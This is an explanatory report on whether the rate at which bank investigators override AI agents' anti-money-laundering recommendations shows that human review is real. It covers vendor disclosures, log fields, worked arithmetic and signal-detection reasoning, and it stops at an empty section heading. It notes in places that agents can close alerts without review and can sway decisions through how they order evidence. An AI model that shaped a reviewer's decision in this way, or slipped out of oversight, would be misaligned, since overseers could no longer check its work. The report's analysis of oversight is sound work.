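# Override rates as evidence that human review of compliance agents is real

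## What an investigator signs when an agent recommends the outcome

Banks must monitor payments through their accounts for signs of money laundering, sanctions evasion and fraud, and report anything that looks suspicious to the authorities. Software does most of this monitoring, and raises an alert for someone to investigate when a payment or pattern of payments matches one of its rules. Some banks now give the investigation to an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that gathers the evidence and recommends an outcome. A human investigator then accepts the recommendation or changes it. The override rate is the share of recommendations that the human changes, and people often cite it as evidence that the human review is real.

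The strength of an override rate as evidence that human review is real depends on what the investigator can see when signing, and on whether anyone ever finds out if the investigator or the agent was right.

### One alert, from flag to sign-off

A hypothetical restaurant owner in the United States makes four cash deposits in eight days, of $9,400, $9,100, $9,600 and $8,900. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one business day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Splitting up deposits to stay under that threshold is called structuring and is itself illegal. Banks therefore run rules that search for cash amounts just below it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives $7,000 to $10,000 as an example of such a range. The bank in *Machine Learning in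 Transaction Monitoring* (2022) was testing a system that ran every incoming transaction through 70 to 100 rules of this general kind.

The four deposits trigger an alert, but so can a house sale, an inheritance or a gift. In joint answers with four other regulators, FinCEN (2025) confirmed that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to report anything. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rule, so someone has to look into why the customer made the deposits.

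*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an anti-money laundering (AML) system for this step. For each alert, the system retrieves the rule that fired, the surrounding transactions, the customer's file, the bank's own policies and any notes on similar past cases. The language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It also gives a confidence level, suggested next steps and a written rationale that must cite evidence for each main claim, and it must list any evidence against its recommendation. In the restaurant's case, the agent might find expected cash takings of about $35,000 a week on file, note that the deposits roughly match, and recommend dismissal. As contrary evidence, it might note that the owner deposited each week's cash all at once until last month.

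On synthetic data, 98% of this system's citations were valid, but it scored only 0.62 on escalations. That score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its escalations that were right with the share of cases needing escalation that it found. Simulated laundering is a weak guide to any real bank's queue, but the gap matters for the reviewer because a properly sourced rationale can accompany a wrong recommendation.

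The investigator then accepts or changes the agent's recommendation. Her recorded decision is the sign-off, and the alert's recorded outcome is its disposition. If she closes the alert, the matter ends. If the sudden change of habit bothers her, she escalates the alert and it becomes a case. After more research, the findings typically go to a person or committee that decides whether the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), the form on which it tells the authorities what it suspects. According to FFIEC, the bank has 30 calendar days to file after a review finds the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. The filing period therefore never starts for an alert that the investigator closes.

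Nobody in this chain has to prove a crime, which is the job of law enforcement. The manual describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment", and examiners should mostly accept it if the bank's process is sound. Under the manual, banks should document decisions both to file and not to file. But FinCEN and its fellow regulators stated in October 2025 that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough if the bank chooses to write one. So for a closed alert, the fullest account of the reasons may well be the one that the agent wrote and the investigator signed.

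### Why most alerts come to nothing, and why the bank rarely learns which

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* puts the share of alerts that are false positives at over 90% across the sector. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95–98%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says the share can exceed 98%. Each repeats a number from an earlier publication, so they should not count as three measurements.

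The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a trade group of large US banks, comes closer to a direct count. Its 19 participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 SARs, or about 4 reports per 100 alerts. This ratio is still rough, because several alerts can lead to one report and some reports start with a tip from staff. In sanctions screening, where software compares names against official lists, the median rate of true matches was far lower, at 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million.

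The rules are coarse, and banks have reason to keep them that way, because missing a launderer can bring a heavy fine while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* summarises a statement in which the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, complained that banks tune their systems to catch every past SAR and get far too many alerts as a result.

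False-positive rates depend on the detector. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) covers one month of live use of a system for spotting money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. Over 89% of its alerts proved worth raising, compared with 61% under the older rules. The team had only three analysts, and they read machine-written explanations of why each alert was high-risk, which may have influenced their verdicts. Still, even the 61% from a rule-based system is far above 5%, so anyone quoting a false-positive rate should say which system it describes.

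A deeper problem with all these numbers is that the labels behind them record human opinions. In this literature, a "false positive" is usually an alert that an investigator dismissed, and a "true positive" is one that an investigator reported. If a bank builds or tunes an agent on past dispositions, a high agreement rate partly shows that today's investigators decide as their predecessors did.

Later events seldom correct the label. Money laundering has no direct victim to complain to the bank, as the holder of a stolen card would, so a wrong closure can go unnoticed for years. Banks also get little feedback on the reports they file. According to the American Bankers Association, a bank that files a SAR typically "hears nothing more". Among the banks in the 2017 survey that tracked follow-up, a median of 4% of SARs led to inquiries from law enforcement. The lack of an inquiry doesn't show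 that a report was mistaken, since investigators can search the reports without telling the bank. Banks and examiners can still assess the writing. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* points out that the usual quality measures cover clear prose and correctly ticked boxes at the time of filing, before any investigator outside the bank has handled the case.

Official statistics are less useful than they look for checking whether a bank's judgement was sound. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that 88.6% of the cases opened by the US tax authority's criminal investigators had at least one bank filing tied to the main subject. That is the share of cases with a filing, but a bank needs the share of filings that led to something, out of 4.8 million SARs that year. It also needs information about the alerts it closed, which no government database contains. In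 *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found no comprehensive government-wide data on the outcomes of illicit-finance investigations. As of early 2026, its recommendation to produce some was still open, and the Justice Department had shut down the task-force programme that was building the database.

### What counts as an override

An override is a sign-off whose outcome differs from the one the agent recommended. The override rate is the share of human-reviewed recommendations that were overridden, and the agreement rate is the remainder. When the investigator escalates the restaurant alert that the agent recommended closing, she makes an upward override. Closing an alert that the agent recommended escalating would be a downward override. Accepting the recommended closure doesn't count as an override, even if she works hard to replace the agent's reasoning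 with her own.

A single override rate combines downward and upward overrides, which take very different amounts of effort. A downward override ends the work on an alert, while an upward one begins a case. The Bank Policy Institute told FinCEN in 2024 that a SAR takes 21.41 hours on average, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. FinCEN's own estimate was 1.98 hours. The banks have an interest in a high number, but they also counted the investigation, which FinCEN largely did not. The consequences of error differ too, since a wrong closure leaves a possible crime unreported, while a wrong escalation can put an innocent customer's name in a database that 464 agencies can search.

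Override rates exclude alerts that no human reviews. Among other approaches, the bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* tried closing the lowest-scoring alerts automatically, with a separate team to evaluate those closures. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* recommends keeping manual intervention for the most complex exceptions, typically under 15 to 20% of the total. An override rate from a department that did this would cover only the hardest fifth of the work.

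### What a substantive review requires

A review is substantive when the investigator is free to disagree with the agent, has the information and time to do so, and would have decided differently if the evidence had been different.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A bank can't apply that measure directly to alert review, because it can't count the harm its reviewers prevented if it doesn't know which closures were wrong. The framework's preconditions for oversight are easier to check. Overseers must have the relevant cues available, notice them and interpret them correctly.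 They must also be able and willing to act, and the action must be feasible with the time and means they have.

The restaurant case raises ordinary questions. Does the screen show last month's single weekly deposits, or only the agent's summary? If the fact that doesn't fit the recommendation is ninth on a list, will a tired investigator reach it? Does she know that a change in deposit habits near the reporting threshold is a warning sign?

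An investigator who has an "escalate" button but misses her targets whenever she disagrees with the agent has less authority than her job description implies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the condition that overriding must not harm her career under a throughput metric, meaning a target for cases per day. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

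The business case for agents conflicts with the case for review over how much time a person spends on each alert. McKinsey claims from its own experience that one person can supervise 20 or more agents, with up to a twentyfold gain in productivity. If a human still had to sign off every alert, a twentyfold gain would cut half an hour of work on each one to 90 seconds. FFIEC already warns in its examination procedures that staffing alone should not determine the volume of alerts and investigations, because an understaffed bank might otherwise set its systems to produce fewer alerts. With agents, the same bank can keep every alert and spend less time reviewing each one, and the alert count will not show the difference.

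The last condition, a decision that depends on the evidence, is the hardest to observe. Torres and colleagues test their system for something similar by changing one plausible fact and checking whether the recommendation and its rationale change to match. The same test makes sense for the human. Suppose the restaurant's file had shown expected takings of $5,000 a week and the agent had still recommended dismissal. An investigator who would have signed that too did not review the original recommendation either, though her sign-off may have been correct. The log of the original case would not show that she hadn't reviewed it.

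*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to expect this. It collects research on approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and on anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. It also argues that long use of such systems weakens the skills reviewers need. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents concerns software developers, so it supports only a suspicion that the same happens to bank investigators.

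### Two explanations for the same rate

An override rate depends on at least three other rates. The agent error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong by some independent standard. The catch rate is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The bank's log contains only their combined result.

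A low override rate may mean that the agent is good, or that the investigator is approving everything without checking it. The rate is even harder to interpret when most alerts are innocent. If 95 of every 100 alerts are innocent, an agent that recommended closing every alert without reading any would be right 95% of the time, and a reviewer who caught every mistake would override only 5% of its recommendations.

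A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. It may come from a careful investigator, a bad agent, or an investigator who distrusts the agent and rejects sound advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this last possibility for EU law, which requires providers of high-risk AI to make overseers aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Providers may respond by designing systems that encourage people to overcorrect. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for verifying correction rates, the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews. It warns that a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and also asks for qualitative review of actual cases. In a bank, the people reviewing those cases, like the investigator, would seldom know whether the restaurant owner was hiding anything.

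## What bank compliance agents log when an investigator agrees or overrides

An override rate is only as informative as the records used to calculate it. The agents that banks are now buying keep different records, and some keep none that could be used to calculate an override rate. Most of the public information about these agents comes from their vendors, so it is better evidence of what the vendors promise than of what happens in a bank.

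### What vendors and banks disclose

FIS, which supplies core banking systems, put its AML Investigations Agent on general sale to US banks in October 2026. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic helped FIS build it, and Amalgamated Bank in New York was a design partner. According to FIS (2026), everything the agent produces is a recommendation, and the software will not close a case until an analyst explicitly confirms it. The audit trail records every recommendation, the reasoning behind it and the analyst's final decision. Amalgamated Bank (2026) says its investigators will keep full authority over decisions, including whether to file a SAR.

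A bank could calculate an override rate from that trail, but it may not be able to tell whether an analyst reviewed the agent's output or just clicked through. Although each statement in the output links to a source record, FIS does not mention logging which links the analyst opened or how long she took.

Amalgamated expects the agent to cut the time spent on the first review of an alert by more than 90%, on deeper case investigations by about 98% and on drafting SAR narratives by more than 80%. It projected these savings by comparing its current workflow with what it expects the agent to do, and it was still deploying the agent when FIS announced the figures. McKinsey has seen banks cut human processing time in transaction monitoring investigations by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*.

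FIS presents the agent mainly as a way to save analysts time gathering evidence. But it also cites an estimate that gathering takes 40 to 60% of investigation time, so eliminating it would save 60% at most. To save 98%, the agent would also have to do most of the reading, weighing and writing. A three-hour case would then take under four minutes. Amalgamated may divide its time differently from the industry estimate, but it is hard to see how an investigator could do much more than confirm the agent's work in that time.

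Starling, a British bank, has disclosed less. The Paypers (2026) reported that the bank's agent investigates a transaction-monitoring alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how far people review those decisions, how many alerts the agent handles or what share are false positives. If staff review only the alerts that the agent escalates, they can make only downward overrides, and the override rate will not count alerts that the agent wrongly closed.

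Starling's history is a reason to ask for the numbers. In 2024 the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, fined the bank £29 million for failings in its financial crime controls. The Paypers noted that one failing was the lack of any management information on the volume of sanctions alerts and how it was changing. That finding concerned an older screening system, so it doesn't show that Starling fails to count what the new agent does.

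Sigma360, which sells software for screening customers against sanctions lists and negative news, advertises a dashboard that tracks how often staff override its agent's recommendations. Staff can accept, reject or modify each recommendation, but it is unclear from the launch announcement whether a modification counts as an override. According to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews*, banks can also set the agent to close alerts by itself, in which case there is no sign-off to count. The claim that the agent cuts manual reviews of matches by up to 90% is weak because it comes from the vendor and is qualified by "up to".

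In NICE Actimize's *A Step by Step Look at How Agentic AI Transforms Fraud Investigations* (2026), the agent ranks the findings by importance and writes a briefing with citations, and the investigator chooses the disposition. If the briefing recommends no outcome, the bank has no agreement or override to log. The agent can still influence the decision by what it puts first, but the bank would need something other than an override rate to measure that influence.

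### A usable log record

The most detailed public list of what to log comes from Sardine, a fraud-prevention vendor. The audit trail in Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework* covers the screens and data accessed, the models that the agent consulted and its full rationale. It also identifies the person who accepted, rejected or escalated the recommendation, with timestamps and any comments. Most of these entries describe the agent's work. To judge the review, a bank needs equally close records of the investigator's. For the hypothetical restaurant alert, where the agent recommended dismissal and the investigator escalated, a usable record might look like this:

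| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Model, instructions and policy files in use that day |
| Recommendation and confidence | Dismiss, 85% |
| Evidence shown | Four recent deposits; expected weekly takings; last month's single weekly deposits |
| Evidence opened | Four recent deposits; last month's single weekly deposits |
| Times of display and decision | 10:14:05 and 10:20:40 |
| View recorded beforehand | Unsure |
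| Final outcome | Escalate |
| Reason code | Unexplained change in deposit habits |
| Later reversal | None after 90 days |

Logging the agent's version matters because vendors change their agents while banks are using them. Oracle announced in a release note for its *AI Investigator* that the agent's case recommendations now take account of mitigating factors, which Oracle calls green flags, and that banks need do nothing to enable the change. The restaurant's expected cash takings would be one such factor. If overrides fell the month after an update like this, a bank that hadn't logged the version might attribute the fall to its staff instead of the software.

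The log also has to keep the recommendation the investigator saw, since running the agent again may produce a different one. McKinsey found that agents in published evaluations gave the same answer to the same input in 72 to 100% of repeated runs, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. One bank had set its minimum for consistency at 70%.

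The bank can compare the investigator's effort with the confidence level of each recommendation. If she accepts recommendations at 55% confidence as quickly and as often as those at 95%, she may not be looking at the confidence level or much else in the case.

The log needs separate fields for the evidence the investigator was shown and the evidence she opened. Opening a record doesn't prove that she read it, but if she never clicked the link to last month's deposits, she can't have compared them with this month's. Review time works in a similar way. Four seconds on a two-page summary rules out a careful reading, but ten minutes doesn't prove one, because it may include a phone call. At one Sardine client, sanctions reviews that used to take 5 to 20 minutes took about 30 seconds when the agent recommended accepting the customer and a person made the final decision. That might be enough time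 to check a date of birth against a sanctions list, but not to work out why a restaurant changed its banking habits.

The most informative field is probably the investigator's provisional outcome, entered before she sees the agent's recommendation. Suppose she leans towards escalating an alert, sees that the agent recommends dismissing it, and closes it. The provisional outcome lets the bank see that she changed her mind, which the log would otherwise record as an ordinary agreement. She may have done so because the agent pointed out something she had missed. This field also takes the most time to collect, because she has to study the evidence without the agent's conclusion, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A bank could collect it for a random selection of alerts.

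Reason codes separate errors of fact from differences of judgement, and identify overrides that reflect no mistake by the agent. For example, if a fifth deposit arrives after the agent has finished, the investigator may rightly escalate an alert that the agent had rightly recommended closing. The form should include a reason field for agreements too, because otherwise disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

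If someone later reverses the decision, the bank should add the new outcome to the log, with a name, date and reason, and leave the original sign-off in place.

### One month's log, six override rates

Even a complete log doesn't settle what the override rate is, because the bank still has to choose what to count. Suppose that an agent handles 1,000 alerts in a month. It closes 600 alone and passes 40 to staff without a recommendation. Investigators review its recommendations on the remaining 360:

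- They accept 270 without changes.
- They accept the outcome of 60 but edit the narrative.
- They change 12 from "dismiss" to "monitor".
- They make a bigger change to 18, such as from "dismiss" to "escalate".

Supervisors later reverse 10 of the acceptances, and also reverse 6 of the overrides, which restores the agent's original recommendation. All of these rates come from that one month:

| What the bank counts | Calculation | Rate |
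|---|---|---|
| Changed outcomes, out of recommendations reviewed | 30 ÷ 360 | 8.3% |
| The same, ignoring changes from "dismiss" to "monitor" | 18 ÷ 360 | 5.0% |
| Changed outcomes and edited narratives | 90 ÷ 360 | 25.0% |
| Changed outcomes, out of all alerts sent to staff | 30 ÷ 400 | 7.5% |
| Changed outcomes, out of all alerts | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Outcomes that differ from the recommendation after later review | 34 ÷ 360 | 9.4% |

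Only the first row shows an override rate in the strict sense. A bank may have good reasons to track the other numbers, but it should give them other names.

Edited narratives cause the most confusion. An edit may fix a comma or remove a false claim about a customer. Counting every edit as an override would make the review look more active than it was, but ignoring all edits would hide some of investigators' most careful work. A separate edit rate that counts only changes of fact or reasoning would avoid both problems.

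Whether the log shows partial changes depends on how many outcomes the system offers. If it offers only "close" and "escalate", a bank that wants to keep watching a customer must pick one of them, and the 12 changes to "monitor" could go unrecorded or be logged as full overrides. An investigator might also agree to escalate but name only two of the agent's three accounts. This isn't an override because the outcome is the same, but it could matter a great deal to the owner of the third account.

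In the workflow in Oracle's *Investigative Dashboard*, a case that an approver rejects returns to investigation, so an investigator can sign off on the same case twice. She might accept the agent's closure, get the case back and then escalate it. Her first sign-off is better evidence of how she reviews, because by the second she knows that her supervisor disagrees. The last row of the table mixes first and second sign-offs, so it counts 10 of the supervisors' corrections as the investigators' own and leaves out 6 overrides that the investigators made.

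Logs need a separate category for alerts without a recommendation. At the Sardine client, the agent marked 45% of sanctions reviews as partial matches and left the decision to a compliance officer. The agent had not recommended accepting or declining the customer, so the officer had nothing to override. Including such alerts in the denominator of the override rate makes agreement look more common than it was.

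Automatic closures have a larger effect. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, says regulators will not accept AI making the final decision on an alert, but vendors are offering this anyway. Flagright's chief technology officer said in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that the company's agents can close low-risk alerts by themselves. Nasdaq Verafin planned a similar feature for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Nasdaq Verafin expands Agentic AI Workforce for AML and fraud* (2026). Its new AML agent starts with structuring, the suspected offence in the restaurant alert.

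Suppose the investigators in the example had previously reviewed the 600 easy alerts too and accepted every recommendation. Their override rate would have been 30 out of 960, or 3.1%. Once the agent starts closing those 600 on its own, the rate rises to 8.3%, although the investigators are making the same decisions on the other 360. The override rate can therefore rise because investigators review fewer alerts, so a rise doesn't by itself show that they are reviewing more closely.

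Override rates exclude activity that never raised an alert, whatever denominator is used. For example, tens of billions of dollars in deposits went effectively unmonitored at Bank of America, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026).

### The few published figures

No named bank appears to publish an override rate for a compliance agent. A bank would gain little by doing so, since low and high rates both invite suspicion.

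The closest figures to an override rate come from Sardine, for an unnamed client that runs a card programme. A compliance officer checked the agent's recommendations on new customers whose identity details didn't match. The officer found 100% of the approvals and 90% of the refusals correct, which amounts to override rates of 0% and 10%. Sardine doesn't give the number of each, so the overall rate is unknown. It would be 1% if nine in ten recommendations were approvals, and 5% if half were.

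The first figure shows only that the officer objected to none of the agent's approvals, but Sardine concludes from it that the agent "onboarded no bad actors". Sardine also reports that human reviewers often depart from policy and that their precision was below 95% even when two people checked each decision. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that an agent is perfect.

Other impressive numbers don't measure how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Incore Bank's trial of an onboarding agent reached "up to 99%" accuracy, but this was for extracting data from documents, according to The Paypers. Revolut's US chief executive claims that its AI monitoring does "statistically significantly better" than human reviews, according to PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*. To support that, Revolut would need a way to identify criminal transactions without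 relying on the human reviews, and the article doesn't describe one. Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer told McKinsey that "all judgments remain with our team", but that doesn't show how often the team disagrees with the AI.

### What banks do with the rate

The simplest use of the override rate inside a bank is as an alarm. Sardine compares the agent's recommendations with the compliance officers' decisions, and if accuracy begins to slip, a separate system alerts its engineers to start training a new version. This check takes few resources and can run every day. A sudden rise in overrides might come from a faulty update, a new criminal method or a change in the bank's own policy, and the version and reason fields help distinguish these causes. The alarm will not go off if the agent gets worse and the reviewers keep agreeing with it.

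Small samples also produce false alarms. With 360 recommendations a month and a true override rate of 8.3%, chance alone would often move the monthly rate between about 5.5% and 11%.

Chance matters even more when managers compare investigators. Suppose nine equally careful investigators each receive 40 of those 360 recommendations at random, and each has the same 8.3% chance of overriding any one of them. The chance that at least one investigator overrides nothing all month is about one in four. A manager who asked that person to explain would be reacting to chance. Banks also tend to give harder cases to senior staff, so a fair comparison needs more alerts per investigator and similar alerts for each.

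Banks and vendors also use overrides to improve the agent. Sardine's agents, for example, learn from human decisions on their recommendations. An override with a good reason code can teach the agent something specific, such as that a change in deposit habits matters even when the totals look normal. But the training data also includes agent errors that investigators accepted, which are now labelled as correct, and sound recommendations that investigators wrongly changed. Training on these mistakes can lower the override rate without making the agent better at finding crime.

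The most consequential use of these records is to decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. Sardine advises banks to start with the agent as a "copilot", whose recommendations people approve, and to let it decide some lower-risk alerts alone once the team trusts it. Korastratum (2026), a small vendor, requires 90% agreement with staff before its banking agents go live. It measures agreement in shadow mode, where the agent works alongside staff without affecting their decisions. If staff don't see the agent's output, their agreement is better evidence than a sign-off, because the agent can't have influenced them. But 90% is a low bar for alerts, because an agent that recommended closing every alert would pass if staff closed at least 90% of them.

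Cost also gives banks a reason to review less of an agent's output. For a customer service task in banking, McKinsey puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent, according to The Tribune. McKinsey lists checking a sample of the output instead of all of it as one way to cut that cost, but warns that regulated work calls for caution. A low override rate supports switching to sampling only if the earlier reviews were real, which the rate alone can't show.

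Sampling also leaves a lot of room for error. In the example, the agent closes 3,600 alerts alone in six months. If the bank checked a random 300 of them and found no mistakes, there could still be up to about 35 wrong closures among the 3,600, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate assumes that the person checking would recognise any wrong closure in the sample.

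## One alert queue worked through: what a given override rate can mean

In this invented example, a bank's agent makes a recommendation on each of 10,000 alerts, and investigators sign off every alert. The example assumes a complete list of the agent's wrong recommendations, which no real bank has. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent can recommend only "close" or "escalate", so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right outcome.

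Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of the alerts. That makes 200 wrong recommendations and 9,800 correct ones. If the investigators catch 80% of the errors, they make 160 overrides. If they also override 0.5% of the correct recommendations, they make another 49. The total is 209, an override rate of 2.09%.

The same sum works for any queue. Write r for the override rate, e for the agent error rate, d for the catch rate and f for the false override rate:

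r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The first term, e·d, is the wrong recommendations that the investigators overrode, and the second is the correct ones that they overrode, both as shares of all recommendations. The bank can get only r from its log, not the two terms separately.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation for a test that misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. In a bank, the investigator is the test, an override is a positive result and a wrong recommendation is the disease. Rearranging the equation gives e = (r − f) ÷ (d − f), so a bank that knew how often its investigators override wrong recommendations (d) and correct ones (f) could use their override rate (r) to estimate how often the agent is wrong (e).

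Their worked example shows how precisely d and f have to be known. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's mistakes reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been close to zero or three times the estimate. Most of this uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 people without HIV. A bank that estimated its false override rate from a few dozen alerts would get a result no more precise.

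### The same rate from different reviewers

Suppose the agent is still wrong on 2% of alerts, but the investigators barely read them. They catch 5% of the errors and never override a correct recommendation. They override 10 recommendations and sign off on 190 wrong ones.

Suppose the bank instead has a far better agent, wrong on only 0.1% of alerts, and investigators who catch every error. The queue contains 10 wrong recommendations, and the investigators override all 10. The override rate is 0.1%, the same as in the previous case, where the review let 95% of the errors through.

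The investigators who made 209 overrides at the start were careful. Investigators who overrode 2.09% of the recommendations at random, perhaps because a manager expects to see some disagreement, would also make 209. About 4 of these would happen to fall on wrong recommendations, and the other 205 would change correct ones. The bank would end up with about 401 wrong outcomes, twice as many as if it had followed the agent every time.

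| Reviewer | Agent error rate | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct recommendations changed | Errors signed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely reads | 2% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Catches everything | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 2% | 209 | 160 | 49 | 40 |
| Overrides at random | 2% | 209 | 4 | 205 | 196 |

The equation for e cannot be used for random overriding, because d and f are equal and their difference is zero. As Edwards and colleagues explain for medical tests, a test equally likely to flag the sick and the healthy gives no information about how common the disease is. The random reviewer's override rate would be 2.09% even if the agent were wrong half the time.

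The share of overrides that correct a real error does distinguish the careful investigators from the random overrider. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formula for the share of positive test results that are true positives. For a bank's overrides, the formula is e·d ÷ r, which gives 77% for the careful investigators and 2% for the random overrider.

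This share also depends on the agent. If the careful investigators worked with the better agent, which is wrong on 0.1% of alerts, they would make about 58 overrides, of which 8 would correct errors and 50 would introduce them. Only 14% of their overrides would be right, although they would be reviewing as well as before.

Real people can be much closer to the random overrider than to the careful investigator. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI designed to be right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice: 9.7% of all advice was wrong and overridden, and 20.8% was correct and overridden. That gives a catch rate of 39% and a false override rate of 28%, where random overriding would have given 30.5% for both. This was an online experiment with used cars, so the scores aren't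 an estimate for trained investigators, but they show that people can disagree with an AI often and sincerely while still missing most of its errors.

### Objecting more often without getting better at it

The catch rate and the false override rate tend to move together. Both depend on a person's ability to tell errors from correct output and on their threshold, meaning how much evidence they need before objecting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate ability from threshold.

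The theory puts ability on a scale where 0 means guessing. Under its standard assumptions, the careful investigators in the invented queue would score about 3.4, and the car-price participants, taken as a group, about 0.3. Suppose investigators with a score of 2 work with the agent that is wrong on 2% of alerts. If they object only when they are very sure, so that f is 0.5%, they catch 28% of the errors and make about 105 overrides. If their manager tells them to object more readily and f rises to 5%, they catch 64% of the errors and make about 618 overrides.

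The override rate has gone from 1% to 6% without anyone getting better at spotting errors. The change may still be worthwhile, since the investigators now catch 128 errors instead of 56, but they also change 441 more recommendations that were correct. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed crime is compared with a needless investigation, which the override rate doesn't measure.

### What an independent error rate can prove

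The override rate becomes much more useful once the bank has measured e independently, for example by having second investigators decide a random sample of alerts blind. The number of false overrides can't be below zero, so e·d can't be larger than r. Dividing both by e gives an upper limit on the catch rate:

d ≤ r ÷ e

If the override rate is 0.1% and the agent is wrong on 2% of alerts, the investigators caught at most 5% of its errors. In a queue of 10,000 alerts, 10 overrides can correct at most 10 of the 200 errors. The share is below 5% if any of those overrides were wrong.

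The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of e. Suppose the second investigators check 500 recommendations and find 10 wrong. That is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. At 1%, the first investigators could have caught up to 10% of the errors, which is still very poor. A bigger danger is that some of the 10 were the second investigators' own mistakes. The true e would then be lower than the check suggests, and the limit would be too low, which would be unfair to the first investigators.

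This reasoning can show that a review was weak but not that it was good. With 209 overrides and 200 errors, the upper limit on the share of errors caught exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. A high override rate doesn't give a useful lower limit either, because all 209 overrides could have fallen on the 9,800 correct recommendations.

The one small exception is that if a bank could show that its investigators do better than chance, it would know that their catch rate is at least as high as their override rate. This is because the override rate is a weighted average of d and f, so it must lie between them. In the car-price experiment, this would have guaranteed a catch rate of at least 30.5%, which is informative. For a bank with an override rate of 2.09%, the guaranteed minimum is only 2.09%, which is too low to be of much use.

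### Why agreement can't vouch for both the agent and the reviewer

A vendor might cite a 99.9% agreement rate as proof that its agent is accurate, because trained investigators almost never objected. The bank might cite the same figure when it tells an examiner that the investigators check everything and that overrides are rare because the agent is good. The vendor is assuming that the investigators would have noticed errors, and the bank is assuming that there were few errors to notice. If each relies on the other's claim to support its assumption, the reasoning is circular and neither has any evidence.

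Here are some of the combinations that would produce 10 overrides in 10,000 alerts, if all the overrides were right:

| Agent error rate | Catch rate | Wrong recommendations signed off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| 1% | 10% | 90 |
| 2% | 5% | 190 |
| 10% | 1% | 990 |

A record of agreements and overrides gives no reason to favour the top row over the bottom one. To choose between them, the bank has to measure either e or d using evidence from outside the log. It could check the agent's recommendations independently, and it could also test its investigators on deliberately worsened advice, an approach that *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) discusses.

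Published results give no reason to assume that the top row is the usual one. The system that Torres and colleagues built scored 0.62 on escalations in synthetic data. On the same data, a language model given limited alert details and none of the system's retrieved evidence scored 0.41, which was worse than older machine-learning methods. These scores can't be converted into an error rate for a real queue, but a bank that assumes its agent is wrong on one alert in a thousand should be able to give evidence for that rate.

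Even knowing e doesn't tell us how accurate the final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. If they override it exactly when it's wrong, the final decisions are 100% accurate. If they override only correct advice, accuracy drops to 33.3%. In the invented queue, with 200 errors and 200 overrides, the same calculation gives a range from 100% down to 96%, or from no wrong outcomes to 400.

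### Closures and escalations need separate rates

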